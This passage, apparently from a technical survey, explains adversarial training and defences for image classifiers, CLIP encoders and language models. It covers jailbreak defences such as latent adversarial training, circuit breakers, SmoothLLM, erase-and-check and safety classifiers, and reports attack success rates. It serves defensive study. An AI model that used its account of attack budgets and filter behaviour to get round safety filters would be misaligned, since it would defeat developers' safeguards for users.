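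When training used only the ℓ2 attack, ALR also raised accuracy under two attacks not used in training, from 2.08% to 48.23% under StAdv and from 44.94% to 65.46% under ReColor. Accuracy under the ℓ2 attack barely changed, and clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Training took about twice as long. The StAdv score comes from a single 20-step attack, so a stronger attack might lower it.

The benefit was much smaller against a wider set of twelve attacks. A weaker version of the penalty raised union accuracy from 0.10% to 5.94%. Penalising the change in logits under random noise, which needs no search, achieved a similar 6.23% but lowered accuracy under the training attack by over three points.

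Defenders can also update a network when a new attack appears, though it may then become less robust to earlier ones. Fine-tuning the ℓ2-trained network on StAdv alone cut its ℓ2 accuracy from 69.7% to 45.45%. With ALR in both initial training and fine-tuning, ℓ2 accuracy fell only to 62.22%. After a sequence of four attacks, an updated network that was also trained on the earlier ones had a union accuracy of 34.92%, compared with 37.44% for MAX training from scratch on all four, and took less than half the training time.

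Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, studied such conflicts among 21 attacks. Training on ℓp attacks improved robustness to most other attacks, such as blur, fog and distortion, but training on most of these other attacks reduced ℓp robustness. Their method therefore chooses one attack for each training step, favouring those that have recently lowered the loss without raising it for other attacks.

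### Robust image–text encoders

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on pairs of images and captions. It turns an image and a text into vectors, called embeddings, that point in similar directions when the two match. To classify an image, it compares the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP can therefore handle classes that were not specified during training, which is called zero-shot classification. Many language models that accept images use an encoder of this kind, so one weakness can affect many systems.

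Without a defence, CLIP's average accuracy over 14 datasets falls from 62.03% on clean images to 0.05% under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of only 1/255, according to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026).

Adversarial training from scratch on this scale takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually fine-tune the image encoder instead. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) credits TeCoA, from Chengzhi Mao and others, as the first such method. TeCoA perturbs each image so that it matches the correct class phrase less closely, then trains the encoder to restore the match. This is Mądry-style training with text embeddings as the final layer. But it trains the encoder on only one list of classes, and accuracy on other tasks falls.

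FARE, which Christian Schlarmann and others introduced in 2024, needs no labels or text. Writing φ for the encoder in training and φ₀ for a frozen copy of the original, it minimises

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂².

If an embedding moves by a distance r, its dot product with any text vector of length one changes by at most r. A small loss therefore protects classification with any list of classes. The loss also penalises drift on clean images, because δ = 0 is among the allowed perturbations, but some drift remains in practice. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) found that with FARE, the top-ranked caption was correct for 78.3% of clean photographs, down from 86.0%.

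Researchers disagree about whether the penalty should apply to embeddings or to class scores. An earlier method, PMG-AFT, benefited from matching the original model's class scores but not its embeddings. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* uses both penalties and found that clean accuracy depended on matching embeddings. It trains on web images and captions, and its attacks distort the embeddings directly, which may explain the difference.

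Captions also seem to be better training targets than class names. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports average robust accuracy about 12% higher at 2/255 and 6.5% higher at 4/255 than methods trained on class labels, with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. Its encoder also made LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images, more robust.

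*What Makes VLMs Robust?* reports the best balance between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Its method, R-Adapt, has a clean accuracy of 64% to 67%, while the fine-tuned encoders it was compared with have 49% to 56%. One version needs no training and averages 48.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 48.2% for TeCoA. The paper reports accuracy separately for each component of AutoAttack, so accuracy under the full set would be lower.

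Nearly all these tests perturb only the image. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) also includes attacks on the text and on both inputs together.

### Why text has no obvious norm ball

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.01. Changes can be measured by counting edits instead, but the count is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning with one edit, while a faithful paraphrase may replace almost every word. The set of possible changes is also enormous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill 20 positions.

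A prompt usually has no single correct label either. Most defences for language models aim to stop a model from giving harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. The equivalent of clean accuracy is usefulness on ordinary requests. A model that refuses everything would be perfectly robust but useless, so a defence's refusal rate on harmless requests matters as much as its robustness.

### Adversarial training on embeddings and activations

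Inside the model, text becomes continuous. The first layer replaces each token with an embedding, and later layers turn these into further vectors, the hidden activations. Sophie Xhonneux and others applied the min–max objective to the embeddings in 2024. In outline, the loss is

max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of L_safe( e(x) + δ ) + λ·L_useful,

where e(x) holds the prompt's embeddings, δ_i is the change to token i, L_safe is low when the model refuses a harmful request, and L_useful is the ordinary loss on harmless text. Gradients make the search far faster than trying different tokens. Latent adversarial training, which Stephen Casper and others proposed the same year, perturbs the hidden activations instead, on the theory that many different prompts may trigger the same internal process.

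The weakness is that most points in a ball around an embedding match no token, and a reworded request can lie far outside the ball. MixAT, which Csaba Dékány and others introduced in 2025, therefore rewords harmful requests and then perturbs the embeddings of the new wording. This resembles SABR, which puts a small box around an attacked image. As the counterpart of union accuracy, Dékány and others counted a request as a failure if any of several attacks succeeded. MixAT's failure rate was below 20%, compared with over 50% for earlier defences, and training took about as long as with embedding perturbations alone.

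An attack's budget can also be the length of the text it adds. Shaopeng Fu and others proved in 2025, for a simplified transformer, that training on additions about √M long is enough to withstand additions of length M. If this carried over exactly to real models, training on 10 added tokens would protect against 100, up to a constant factor.

### Penalties on internal representations

Circuit breakers, from Andy Zou and others in 2024, use a penalty instead of a search. Let h₀ be the original model's activations and h those of the model in training. The loss is

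a·max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text + b·‖h − h₀‖₂ on harmless text.

The first term pushes the activations for harmful content away from their original direction, so that the model can't continue coherently. The second term keeps the activations for other content as they were, much as FARE does for images. Training doesn't use any attacks.

On Llama-3-8B, the average success rate of the attacks tested fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, went from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. On a Mistral model, the success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% and the score from 7.60 to 7.53. On a related model with adversarial training on token sequences, the attacks had a success rate of 31.7% and the MT-Bench score was only 6.00, though differences in the underlying training may explain part of that gap.

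Such figures are probably optimistic, because many published defences for both image and language models have looked much weaker under adaptive evaluations than first reported.

### Smoothing over altered prompts

Randomised smoothing has a counterpart for text that provides a real certificate. For text classifiers, Jiehang Zeng and others proposed in 2021 to hide all but k of a text's n words at random, classify many such copies and take a vote. If an attacker replaces r words, a copy shows none of them with probability

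C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. Only the remaining copies can change their votes. With 50 words, 10 of them visible and two replaced, 64% of copies are unaffected. The attack can therefore shift the vote by at most 36 percentage points, and a class with more than 86% of the votes is safe. The drawback is that the classifier has to work from a fifth of the text.

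SmoothLLM, from Alexander Robey and others in 2023, applies voting to a language model's replies. It changes a small share of the characters in each copy of the prompt, generates a reply to each, and returns one that agrees with the majority on whether to refuse. If each copy independently gets a safe reply with probability 0.8, at least six out of ten will be safe 97% of the time. At 0.4, the figure is 17%, so voting makes a safe reply less likely when most copies fail. The method's guarantee assumes that random changes usually disable an attack, which may not be true of a plainly worded request. Ten copies also take about ten times as much computation, and misspelled prompts can lower the quality of the answers.

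Aounon Kumar and others avoided that assumption in 2023 with erase-and-check. Suppose an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request. The defence runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then removes tokens from the end one at a time, up to d, and checks each shorter version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. One version is the original request, so if the filter recognises that request, no permitted addition can hide it. This guarantee is exact, but it doesn't cover paraphrases. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of checks grows quickly. A 50-token prompt with up to three insertions has 20,876 versions to check. Each extra check is another chance to reject a harmless prompt. If each of 21 checks had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless prompt, 19% of harmless prompts would be rejected.

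### Filters in deployed systems

Developers can also train separate classifiers to screen a language model's inputs and outputs, without changing the model itself. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025) are trained on synthetic conversations, generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content, then varied in style and language. In an automated test, they cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computation.

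A version from 2026 first checks conversations using the model's own hidden activations, which takes little computation, and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Anthropic reports that this version refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic and uses a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that reads every conversation in full.
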